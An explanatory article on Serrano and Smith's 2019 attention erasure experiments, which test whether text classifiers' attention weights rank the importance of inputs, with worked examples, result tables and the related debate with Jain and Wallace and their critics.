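# Serrano and Smith's attention erasure tests: "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019)

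## How does the attention erasure test work?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah A. Smith tested whether a text classifier's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of a document counts, show which parts drove the classifier's decision. They concluded that the weights are a noisy guide to importance, and that ranking the parts by gradient (how fast the output changes as a weight changes) often finds the decisive ones sooner. They presented the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence in July 2019. Both worked at the University of Washington, where Smith supervised Serrano's doctorate, according to Serrano's academic CV (2025).

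A text classifier sorts documents into classes. It might give a restaurant review one to five stars, or label a question as sport or health. Attention came to these systems from machine translation. Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that keeps a separate vector for every source word and computes a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. The weights in that average, called attention weights, are never negative and sum to 1. On an English-to-French test set, the model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while a comparable model without attention scored 17.82.

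### From words to a decision

Yang, Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to classification in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016), and Serrano and Smith based their models on that design. The simplest such classifier has one attention layer and works as follows.

1. The model looks up a vector for each word in a table that it learned during training.
2. An encoder turns these into new vectors, $h_1, h_2, \dots$, one per word. It can mix in information from the surrounding words, so that "good" gets a different vector in "not good" than in "very good". This mixing is contextualisation.
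3. The attention layer computes a score for each of the new vectors.
4. A softmax function converts the scores into attention weights: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every weight positive and the sum 1.
5. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the document vector.
6. A linear classification layer computes one score per class from the document vector, and a second softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the decision.

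Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network (HAN) goes through steps 2 to 5 twice, first to build sentence vectors from words and then a document vector from sentences. Serrano and Smith also trained flat networks (FLANs), which have a single attention layer over all the words. The erasure test changes only the last attention layer. The vectors that this layer averages are the attended items, which represent sentences in a HAN and words in a FLAN.

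Steps 3 and 4 use what the literature calls additive attention. For an item with vector $h_i$, the weight $\alpha_i$ is

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}$$

The model learns the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ in training. The score of an item is $u_i^\top c$, which is large when $u_i$ points in the same direction as $c$. Yang and colleagues describe $c$ as a fixed query, "what is the informative word", which the layer applies to every item. In translation, the query changes with each output word, but a classifier makes only one decision per document, so one learned query is enough.

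The classification layer is linear and the attention weights sum to 1, so a document's score for a class is the weighted average of the scores its items would get if each were the whole document.

Consider an invented example in which a document has three attended items, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classification layer has two classes, A and B, and no constant term. On its own, item 1 would score 1 for A and 1 for B, item 2 would score 3 for A and 0 for B, and item 3 would score 0 for A and 2 for B. Weighting these scores by attention gives the document 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4 for A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 for B. The softmax turns these totals into a probability of 0.62 for A, so the predicted class is A.

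### Why people read the weights as explanations

Shading each word in proportion to its attention weight produces a heatmap that looks like an account of what the model relied on. Researchers have interpreted the weights this way since attention was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source word's vector in producing the next word of the translation. They printed grids of weights in which English words lined up with their French equivalents, even where the two languages order noun and adjective differently. Yang and colleagues listed two benefits of attention, accuracy and insight into the model's decision. Their heatmaps of restaurant reviews highlighted "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible", and the weight on "good" tended to be higher in reviews with higher ratings. By 2019 this interpretation was common enough that Jain and Wallace (2019),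 in *Attention is not Explanation*, a study independent of Serrano and Smith's, could cite a series of papers that credited attention with making models interpretable.

These pictures are plausible explanations because the dark words are the ones a human reader would have picked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents how the model reached that prediction.

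They also imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. People would make better decisions with this system because they could take highlighted punctuation as a sign of a wrong answer. But the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so a heatmap's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either.

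People still read attention weights as explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is still in use. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 article abstracts each, with attention weights displayed on the words in several styles. The experts rated the highlighting low for helpfulness, at most around 3 out of 5. These ratings measure how helpful the experts found the heatmaps, and even high ratings would not have shown whether the highlighted words produced the predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction to a newer method that describes a model's workings in prose. A description of the model as deciding to soften bad news, for example, is highly plausible but may be unfaithful.

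Serrano and Smith's test concerns only faithfulness, so it does not use the correct labels. When a classifier gets a document wrong, an explanation that identifies what caused the error is still faithful. They also do not ask people whether the highlighted words look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg later recommended both restrictions for faithfulness tests in general, because human judgements and labels shift the evaluation towards plausibility.

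To get a testable claim, Serrano and Smith read a heatmap as an importance ranking, in which item *i* mattered more to the model's output than item *j* if it has a higher attention weight. Only the order counts, so this reading doesn't assume that twice the weight means twice the influence. In the example, the ranking is item 1, then item 2, then item 3. Item 1's top rank already looks suspicious, since the item scores the same for both classes.

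### Erasing a weight

The test compares two runs of the classification layer on the same document. The first run uses the original attention weights. For the second, the experimenter sets one or more of them to zero, divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and feeds the new weighted average to the classification layer. Any difference in the output is the effect of erasing those weights.

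Erasing item 1, which has the most attention, raises the weights of items 2 and 3 from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The document now scores 1.8 for A and 0.8 for B, so the decision is still class A, which is more probable than before. Erasing only item 2 instead changes the weights of items 1 and 3 to about 0.71 and 0.29. The scores are then about 0.71 for A and 1.29 for B, so the decision changes to class B.

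A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If $s$ is the document's score for a class and $s_i$ is item *i*'s own score for it, then erasing item *i* gives

$$s' = s + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - s_i)$$

The effect of removing an item equals the difference between its score and the document's, multiplied by a factor that depends on the item's weight. Item 1 has the largest multiplier in the example (exactly 1, against 0.43 for item 2), but its scores are close to the document's, so removing it changes little. Item 2 scores 3 for class A, compared with the document's 1.4, and removing it changes the outcome.

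Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had already used erasure in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They zeroed single dimensions of word vectors, zeroed units inside the network and deleted words from the text, and in each case measured how much the probability of the correct label fell. Serrano and Smith erased at the attention layer instead, to separate that layer's effect from the encoder's. Deleting a word from the text makes the encoder compute new vectors for the words around it, and the attention layer then computes new weights for everything. If the output changes, nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the missing word's attention weight. Erasing at the attention layer leaves all the other vectors unchanged.

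Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because they were concerned that measurements made without rescaling would not represent the model's normal behaviour. In the example, erasing item 1 without rescaling would leave weights that sum to 0.5, and the document vector would be half as long as it is with rescaling. The classification layer was never trained on vectors shrunk in this way, because the weights always summed to 1 during training. However, rescaling also increases the weights of the other items. Class A gains in the example because erasing item 1 doubles the weight of item 2. The test therefore measures the combined effect of removing an item and proportionally increasing the weights of all the others.

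Serrano and Smith describe their criterion as the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet. The weights only have to correctly rank the importance of the vectors they directly multiply. The encoder may have already mixed information from many other words into each vector, and the test does not account for this. A heatmap over words is reliable only if the ranking is right and each vector still represents its own word. Jain and Wallace use a stricter standard, asking whether attention explains the model's decision in terms of its inputs.

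### Two measures of change

Serrano and Smith measure the difference between the two runs in two ways. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Write $p$ for the original class probabilities, $q$ for those after erasure, and $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$ for their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

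where *k* runs over the classes. Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, explains as the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and can never exceed log 2, which is about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The other measure is the decision flip, which is whether the model ranks a different class first after the erasure. It is cruder than the divergence, but it matches how people use heatmaps, which is mostly to ask why the model chose the class it did. The divergence also detects changes in confidence that don't change the decision, but it doesn't show whether the winning class gained or lost probability. The two measures give the following results for the example.

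| Erased | Remaining weights | Scores for A and B | Probability of A | JS divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.40, 0.90 | 0.62 | 0 | A |
| Item 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.80, 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.007 | A |
| Item 2 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.71, 1.29 | 0.36 | 0.035 | B |
| Item 3 | 0.625, 0.375 | 1.75, 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.010 | A |
| Items 1 and 2 | 1 | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.145 | B |

The simplest version of the test erases one weight at a time. Serrano and Smith take the most attended item, which they call $i^*$, and another item *r* drawn at random from the same document, erase each separately, and subtract:

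$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

If the top weight marks the most important item, the difference should be positive. In the example, it is negative whichever item is drawn (−0.028 for item 2 and about −0.003 for item 3), so the most attended item has the least effect of the three.

For decision flips, the test compares counts over many documents. Erasing only $i^*$ should flip the decision far more often than erasing only *r*, which should almost never flip it. The example would count against this expectation whenever item 2 was drawn as *r*.

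### From single weights to whole rankings

Erasing one item at a time can miss items that matter only as a group. If several sentences in a question about sport each reveal the topic, erasing any one of them won't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith therefore added a test that erases sets of items. It works down an importance ranking from the top, erasing one more item each time and rescaling the remaining attention weights, until the decision flips. The test measures the fraction of the document's items that must be erased, which is small when the ranking puts the decisive items first.

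In the example, erasing items in descending order of attention takes two erasures to change the model's decision. Erasing item 1 doesn't change it. Erasing item 2 as well leaves only item 3, and the decision changes to class B.

Whether two removals is a lot depends on the size of the smallest set that would flip the decision. Finding that set for certain means searching the possible subsets, whose number doubles with each additional item. Ten sentences have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and a hundred words have more than 10³⁰. The three items in this example have only seven, which are easy to check by hand, and the smallest set that flips the decision is item 2 alone. Li and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to look for small decision-flipping sets of words. Serrano and Smith used a method that needed less computation. They ran the same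 test with other rankings, reasoning that if another ranking repeatedly flips the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking has missed a smaller set. This comparison can show that attention order is not the best available, but it cannot show that attention order found the minimal set, even if it needs fewer removals than the other rankings tested.

There were three rivals. Random order is the floor, which attention has to beat to count as informative at all. The gradient ranking orders items by how fast the probability of the predicted class rises with each attention weight. The product ranking multiplies that gradient by the weight itself, so that an item needs both to come out on top. The function whose gradient they take is

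$$d(x) = \frac{\exp(\max_i x_i)}{\sum_i \exp x_i}$$

where $x$ is the vector of class scores, so that $d(x)$ is the probability of whichever class the model ranks first. With two classes and A in the lead, the gradient for an item works out as the probability of A, times the probability of B, times the item's score for A minus its score for B. The first two factors are 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235, for every item. The score differences are 0, 3 and −2.

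| Item | Attention weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.09 |

Gradient order and product order both begin with item 2 and flip the decision after one removal. Random order begins with item 2 one time in three. Item 3's negative gradient shows that it is evidence against class A, so an order meant to overturn a decision for A should erase it last. Attention weights cannot show this because they are never below zero.

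Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient as the true measure of importance. It describes the effect of a very small change in an attention weight, while erasure removes the whole weight, and the two can give different results in a model with many items.

If the decision hasn't changed by the time only one item is left, the experimenters erase that item too and give the classification layer a vector of zeros. The layer still outputs a class, and if that is the original class, no order of removal flips the decision. Serrano and Smith excluded those documents from the comparison, along with any that had only one attended item and so only one possible ranking.

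## What happened when attention weights were erased?

Serrano and Smith ran the tests on 24 classifiers, training six model designs on each of four datasets. Yahoo Answers contains questions to sort into ten topics. The other three datasets contain reviews whose ratings the classifier has to predict. IMDB's film reviews have ten possible ratings, while Amazon's product reviews and Yelp's reviews of local businesses have five.

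| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test documents | Accuracy of the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 | 72.3–75.5 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 | 45.4–50.3 |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 | 50.2–56.9 |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 | 58.2–63.0 |

The six designs are the HAN and the FLAN, each with one of three encoder options:

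- The recurrent encoder, which Yang and colleagues used in the original HAN, reads a sequence forwards and backwards and carries information along as it goes. The vector for one word can therefore hold information from any other word in the sequence.
- The convolutional encoder builds each vector from an item and its closest neighbours, at most two on either side.
- With no encoder, each word keeps the vector from the model's lookup table, whatever the words around it.

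A HAN encodes at two levels, so its convolutional version mixes neighbouring words within a sentence and then neighbouring sentences. Within each family, the recurrent version was the most accurate on every dataset. Leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

In an appendix, Serrano and Smith say that their Amazon and Yelp models were less accurate than those of Yang's team, although the two teams used different sets of Yelp reviews. They suspected that they had pretrained their word vectors too briefly and that limited memory had forced them to train on batches that were too small. They thought the lower accuracy was harmless because their analysis doesn't depend on how often a model is right. They also saw the same patterns on the datasets where their accuracy matched or came close to the published figures. This second point matters more, because a poorly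 trained model could in principle distribute its attention differently from a well-trained one.

### Erasing one weight

The results of the single-weight test mostly favoured attention. Erasing the most attended item changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item in the vast majority of documents. In the exceptions, the random item's effect was nearly always only slightly larger, and the two items tended to have similar attention weights. The HANs for Yahoo Answers departed most clearly from this pattern, because more of their exceptions had larger gaps between the two weights.

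However, erasing the top item often had almost the same effect as erasing the random item, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher. A gap of 0.4 means that the top item held at least 40% of the attention, so removing it replaced a large part of the document vector. If the output hardly changed, either the rest of the document must have supported much the same classes as the item did, or the model must have been so confident that a shift in the scores made little difference to the probabilities. The difference in effect clearly rose only at still larger gaps, where a single item dominated the attention layer.

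Decision flips gave a similar picture. For the recurrent HANs, these are the percentages of test documents with each outcome when Serrano and Smith erased the top sentence and, separately, a random other sentence:

| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence does | Either one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
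| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

On every dataset, cases where erasing the top sentence's weight flipped the decision but erasing the random sentence's did not were more common than the reverse. They were almost nine times as common on IMDB but less than three times as common on Amazon. The same pattern held in all 24 models, though the gap was small in the convolutional HAN for Yahoo Answers (3.3% against 2.1%).

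The FLANs had the most lopsided results. In the recurrent FLAN for IMDB, erasing only the top word flipped 14.5% of decisions and erasing only the random word flipped 0.1%. This is weak evidence that attention weights identify important words. An average IMDB review has 395 words, so a random word usually has a tiny attention weight, and removing it can hardly change the document vector. Almost any ranking that puts a heavily weighted word first would flip more decisions than a random choice.

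Serrano and Smith found the last column startling. In 84 to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision of a recurrent HAN, even though these models typically assign attention weights to ten or fewer sentences. They thought the likely explanation was redundancy among the sentences. If so, the result doesn't show that the attention ranking was wrong, because these documents had no decisive sentence to rank first. The single-weight test can't distinguish this case from one in which attention ranked the wrong sentence first.

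### Erasing down a ranking

When Serrano and Smith erased items in descending order of attention, the decision often flipped sooner than in random order, so the weights carry some information about importance. But erasing items in order of their gradients usually flipped the decision with fewer removals. In ten of the 16 models that have an encoder (out of 24 in total), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the test documents, often far more. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

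Both figures can be true because the two rankings sometimes tie. Suppose the gradient ranking needs fewer removals on 40% of documents, attention needs fewer on 25%, and they tie on the remaining 35%. The gradient ranking is then faster on less than half of the documents, but still on 1.6 times as many as attention.

The product ranking often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient ranking, which ignored the size of the attention weights, though not always. This small improvement suggests that the size of the weights added little information beyond the gradients. Both rankings needed far fewer removals than the ranking by attention weights alone.

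The attention and gradient-based rankings often disagreed about more than the order of items with tiny weights. This matters because counting erased items could exaggerate the gap between the rankings: most attention weights are tiny, and their order would not matter to someone reading a heatmap. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the tests, addresses this concern by comparing the total attention weight erased under each ranking by the time the decision flipped. If the rankings differed only among tiny weights, these totals would be almost equal. In most models, the totals for the gradient and product rankings were often lower than the total for the attention ranking by about 0.25 or more, which is a quarter of all the attention in the document. So in a substantial number of documents, erasing items in a gradient-based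 order flipped the decision sooner, even though it skipped items with considerable attention and included at least one with much less.

### The first item in each ranking

Serrano and Smith repeated the single-weight test with the top item of the gradient ranking and the top item of the product ranking. The results for the Yelp models are fairly typical. The figures are the percentages of reviews in which erasing the top item alone flipped the decision.

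| Yelp model | Attention's top item | Gradient's top item | Product's top item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, recurrent | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| HAN, convolutional | 14.4 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| HAN, no encoder | 26.4 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| FLAN, recurrent | 8.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| FLAN, convolutional | 12.9 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| FLAN, no encoder | 15.5 | 7.4 | 28.6 |

The product ranking's top item flipped more decisions than attention's in all 24 models. For the gradient ranking, the appendix's text and tables don't match. According to the text, the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 models. When added up, the percentages in the tables show fewer in 10 models and more in 14 (by only 0.1 points in one of the 14), so the text seems to have the two counts swapped.

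Nine of the ten models in which the item ranked first by gradient did worse are FLANs, probably because ranking by gradient doesn't take attention weights into account. The word with the steepest gradient among hundreds may have so little attention that erasing it changes nothing. The product ranking is less likely to put such a word first.

The gradient ranking did better overall in every model with an encoder, including the five where its first item did worse than attention's. In those five models, as Serrano and Smith also inferred, its lead must come from documents where removing the top item in either ranking did not flip the decision.

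These figures also help show whether attention ranks the wrong item first or there is no decisive item to find, which the single-weight test left open. The product ranking's flips give a minimum for the number of documents with a decisive item. In the recurrent HAN for Yelp, at least 14.0% of reviews had a decisive sentence, and erasing the most attended sentence flipped the decision in 10.4%. As far as these rankings can show, most of the reviews that didn't flip had no decisive sentence. In the convolutional FLAN for Amazon, by contrast, at least 35.4% of reviews contained a single word whose erasure would change the predicted rating, but erasing the most attended word changed it in only 8.1%.

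### Late flips

In many models, the experimenters had to erase a surprisingly large fraction of the attention weights before the classification changed. This was true of all the rankings they used to order the erasures, including the gradient-based ones. For several combinations of model and ranking, the median fraction was 1 or very close to it, meaning that at least half of the documents kept their original class until all or nearly all of the weights had been erased.

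Serrano and Smith were less surprised that a large share of the weights had to be erased to flip a decision in the HANs, which have only a few sentences to remove, than in the recurrent FLANs, where the attention layer often covers hundreds of words. A softmax tends to produce a few large weights and many very small ones, so a heatmap of such a document would have a handful of dark words. In many cases, the decision did not depend on the weights of those words, since it flipped only after many of the small weights had been erased too.

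The published fractions probably make the flips look earlier than they were, because they exclude documents that kept their class even when a vector of zeros replaced the document vector. The classification layer always gives the zero vector the same class, so all of the excluded documents had originally received that class. A document with a fraction of exactly 1 kept its original class when only one item remained, and flipped only when the zero vector, an arbitrary replacement, was used.

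Even a perfect ranking explains a decision poorly if many weights must be erased before the decision flips. Serrano and Smith cite Zachary Lipton's 2016 criterion that a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. An explanation that requires a reader to consider hundreds of words together fails that criterion, even when no smaller set would be enough.

### The effect of the encoder

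Decisions flipped after far fewer removals in the convolutional FLANs than in the recurrent ones, and after fewer still in the models without an encoder. The encoderless FLAN for Amazon had a long tail of reviews that took many removals to flip, but only 0.5% to 12.4% of reviews, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their words removed.

Serrano and Smith propose that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a class from a few informative words over the vectors of many others. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles had already reported in 2017 that recurrent encoders in machine translation can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so that the attention weights line up with the wrong word. In a long review whose only negative word is "dreadful", a model without an encoder has negative evidence only in the vector for "dreadful", and erasing that vector's weight removes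 it. A recurrent encoder can copy some of that evidence into the vectors for "the", "hotel" and every other word. Erasing the weight on "dreadful" then leaves plenty of evidence behind, and the decision may not flip until few vectors remain.

The differences between the HANs fit this account. Replacing the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one made flips come only slightly sooner in the HANs, where the final encoder mixes sentences instead of words. The convolutional encoder's five-item window covers a small part of a 395-word film review, but it is longer than the average Amazon review, which has 4.3 sentences. A convolutional encoder in a HAN can therefore spread information almost as widely as a recurrent one.

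Attention also compared better with the gradient when the encoder was removed, with the attention ranking generally as good as the gradient ranking or better. The product ranking still often needed fewer removals. The single-weight test weakly showed the same trend. With less contextualisation, the top item's effect began to diverge from the random item's at slightly smaller gaps in attention.

Spreading may not fully explain the early flips, because random removal also flipped decisions sooner in most of the encoderless models. Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that the decisions were more brittle, especially on Amazon. A model that has only fixed word vectors may predict its class with less confidence to begin with, so that almost any removal can flip the decision. Yahoo Answers was an exception. Its encoderless FLAN was no easier to flip with a single erasure than its FLANs with encoders,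 and Serrano and Smith suggest that topics have clearer keywords than ratings do. "Basketball" identifies a question about sport, whereas "like" and "love" do little to separate a rating of 8 from a rating of 9. Brittleness could account for some of the early flips, but it does not explain why ranking by attention caught up with ranking by the gradient.

Because of the encoder effect, a high weight on a word's vector is not necessarily a high weight on the word. Serrano and Smith do not see this in itself as an argument against attention, but they suggest that it might partly explain why Jain and Wallace, who also used recurrent encoders, found so little connection between attention and the model's decisions.

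### What Serrano and Smith concluded

Serrano and Smith state their conclusion most mildly in the abstract, where they write that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model" but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". In the introduction, they add that attention weights should not serve as justification for a decision. Their harshest statement is in the paper's last sentence, where they write of attention that "as an importance ranking, it fails to explain model decisions". In the same sentence, they allow that attention may be interpretable in other ways, and they claim only for the settings they examined that it is not the optimal way to identify the items responsible for a decision.

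## Do the results show that attention is not an explanation?

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation, a broader conclusion than Serrano and Smith's, and most of the dispute that followed was about Jain and Wallace's experiments. The two studies test different claims, so a reply to one may not apply to the other, although later papers often cite them together as evidence against attention as an explanation.

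### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention shows which input words produced the output. They trained models on binary text classification, question answering and natural language inference, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They reasoned that if attention is a faithful explanation, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

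They measured importance in two ways. One was the size of the output's gradient with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in the output after deleting the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB reviews, labeled only as positive or negative, a model with a recurrent encoder had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A simpler model that processes each word separately reached about 0.65 with the gradients. The lowest figures came from distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, where the recurrent model's τ with the gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

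Long documents contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to random, and this could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accepted this weakness of the measure but pointed out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. A more basic worry is that agreement with another method proves little when nobody knows the right answer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, cite Neely and colleagues, who reject agreement as a test for this reason. The erasure test is less exposed to this worry because it scores each ranking by what happens to the model's decision, not by its similarity to another ranking.

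To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each document's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many documents the change was small, even when one word had held a large weight. For each document, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling did change the output considerably when the model judged from a hospital discharge summary that a patient was diabetic, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

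The correlation in these experiments may be low because the attention layer misranks the vectors it receives, or because the encoder has spread a word's information over other words' vectors. Jain and Wallace suspected the encoder, and the much higher correlation for the simpler model supports them. Serrano and Smith tested for misranking alone and still found it, so their result counts more against attention as an explanation than Jain and Wallace's does, though they word it more mildly.

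### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so it would not produce the weights that a search program made up for a single document. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). A binary classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to a single number, and many different weightings can give the same number.

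Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They retrained the models with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On IMDB, the score was 0.902 with learned attention and 0.879 with uniform weights. On AG News, a set of news articles, it was 0.964 against 0.960. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, at 0.775 against 0.706. They concluded that the two news datasets they had tried could not show whether attention is an explanation, and dropped them.

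Next they took the attention weights from the trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. The table gives the simpler classifier's F1 scores on two medical tasks, on IMDB and on SST (sentences from film reviews).

| Weights imposed on the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
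|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the document-by-document search with the adversary in the last row, a complete model trained to match the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. One IMDB adversary scored 0.906, slightly above the original, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 between its weights and the original ones, out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they thought the earlier search had greatly exaggerated how easy it is. Most adversarial weights were also poor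 guides for the simpler classifier.

That classifier's scores depend on the correct labels, so they show that attention picks out words that are informative for the task, but not that the recurrent model relied on those words. The adversary illustrates the difference. The version whose weights lowered the simpler classifier's score to 0.700 on IMDB scored 0.905 itself, so those weights worked well with the adversary's own vectors but badly with the plain words. Presumably its encoder had put the evidence in the vectors that its attention weighted heavily.

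### How far the reply reaches the erasure results

The argument about exclusivity hardly affects Serrano and Smith, who did not look for other weights that give the same output. A ranking that puts less decisive items ahead of more decisive ones is wrong whether or not other explanations exist, so it does not help to defend attention as one explanation among several.

The objection to detached weights applies in part to erasure, which also overrides what the attention layer computed and sets weights to exactly zero, a value a softmax never outputs. However, erasing a weight is a much smaller change than inventing a new set of weights, because the remaining items keep their proportions to one another. In a long document, erasing one small weight changes almost nothing else. The objection becomes stronger as the experimenter works down the ranking and erases most of the original weights.

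The argument that a task may not need attention is harder to dismiss, because Serrano and Smith reported no uniform-weight baseline. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) provide one for Yelp ratings in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, along with figures for several other tasks. They made the weights uniform either in both training and testing or only when testing a model trained with ordinary attention. They also shuffled the learned weights at test time. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy, or BLEU points for translation.

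| Task and model | Score with attention | Uniform throughout | Uniform only at test time | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, flat | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Yelp, hierarchical | 65.8 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −10.7 |
| IMDB, flat | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

A Yelp model can learn to do almost as well without attention, but replacing the weights of a model trained with attention lowers its score by 6 to 8 points. The trained model therefore uses the weights even though the task doesn't require them. Faithfulness concerns the trained model, so the erasure results are still relevant despite the uniform baseline. The baseline may explain those results, because when a classifier can succeed with almost any weighting, training puts little pressure on the attention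 layer to give the decisive items the highest weights.

### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the contrast between the tasks. In a single-text classifier, an item's attention score depends only on that item's own vector and on parameters that are the same for every document. They showed that this makes the formula a gate, which multiplies each vector by a number computed from that vector to let more or less of it through. In language inference, the score also depends on the second sentence, and in translation, it also depends on the state of the translation so far. They argued that only the weights in these tasks should count as attention, and that the weights in a single-text classifier do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction.

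The algebra is correct, except that a softmax forces the weights to sum to a fixed total, unlike an ordinary gate. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra. A gate that shuts out a vector removes that vector's influence, so the gate's settings could in principle be an excellent guide to importance, and it takes experiments to find out whether they are.

Vashishth and colleagues reran the single-weight erasure test across these tasks. With single texts, they got much the same results as Serrano and Smith. With paired texts and translation, erasing the top item changed the output substantially more. This matters for how far the 2019 result generalises, because Serrano and Smith had focused on text classification and named that as perhaps their most important limitation. They chose it because a decision among five or ten classes does not change easily, whereas in translation almost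 any disturbance could change the next word.

Part of the contrast comes from how the paired-text models work. In the language inference model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform therefore removes all information about the second sentence. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to about 34%, which is what guessing among three classes would give. This shows that the model needs the information in the weights, but any model would fail without half of its input.

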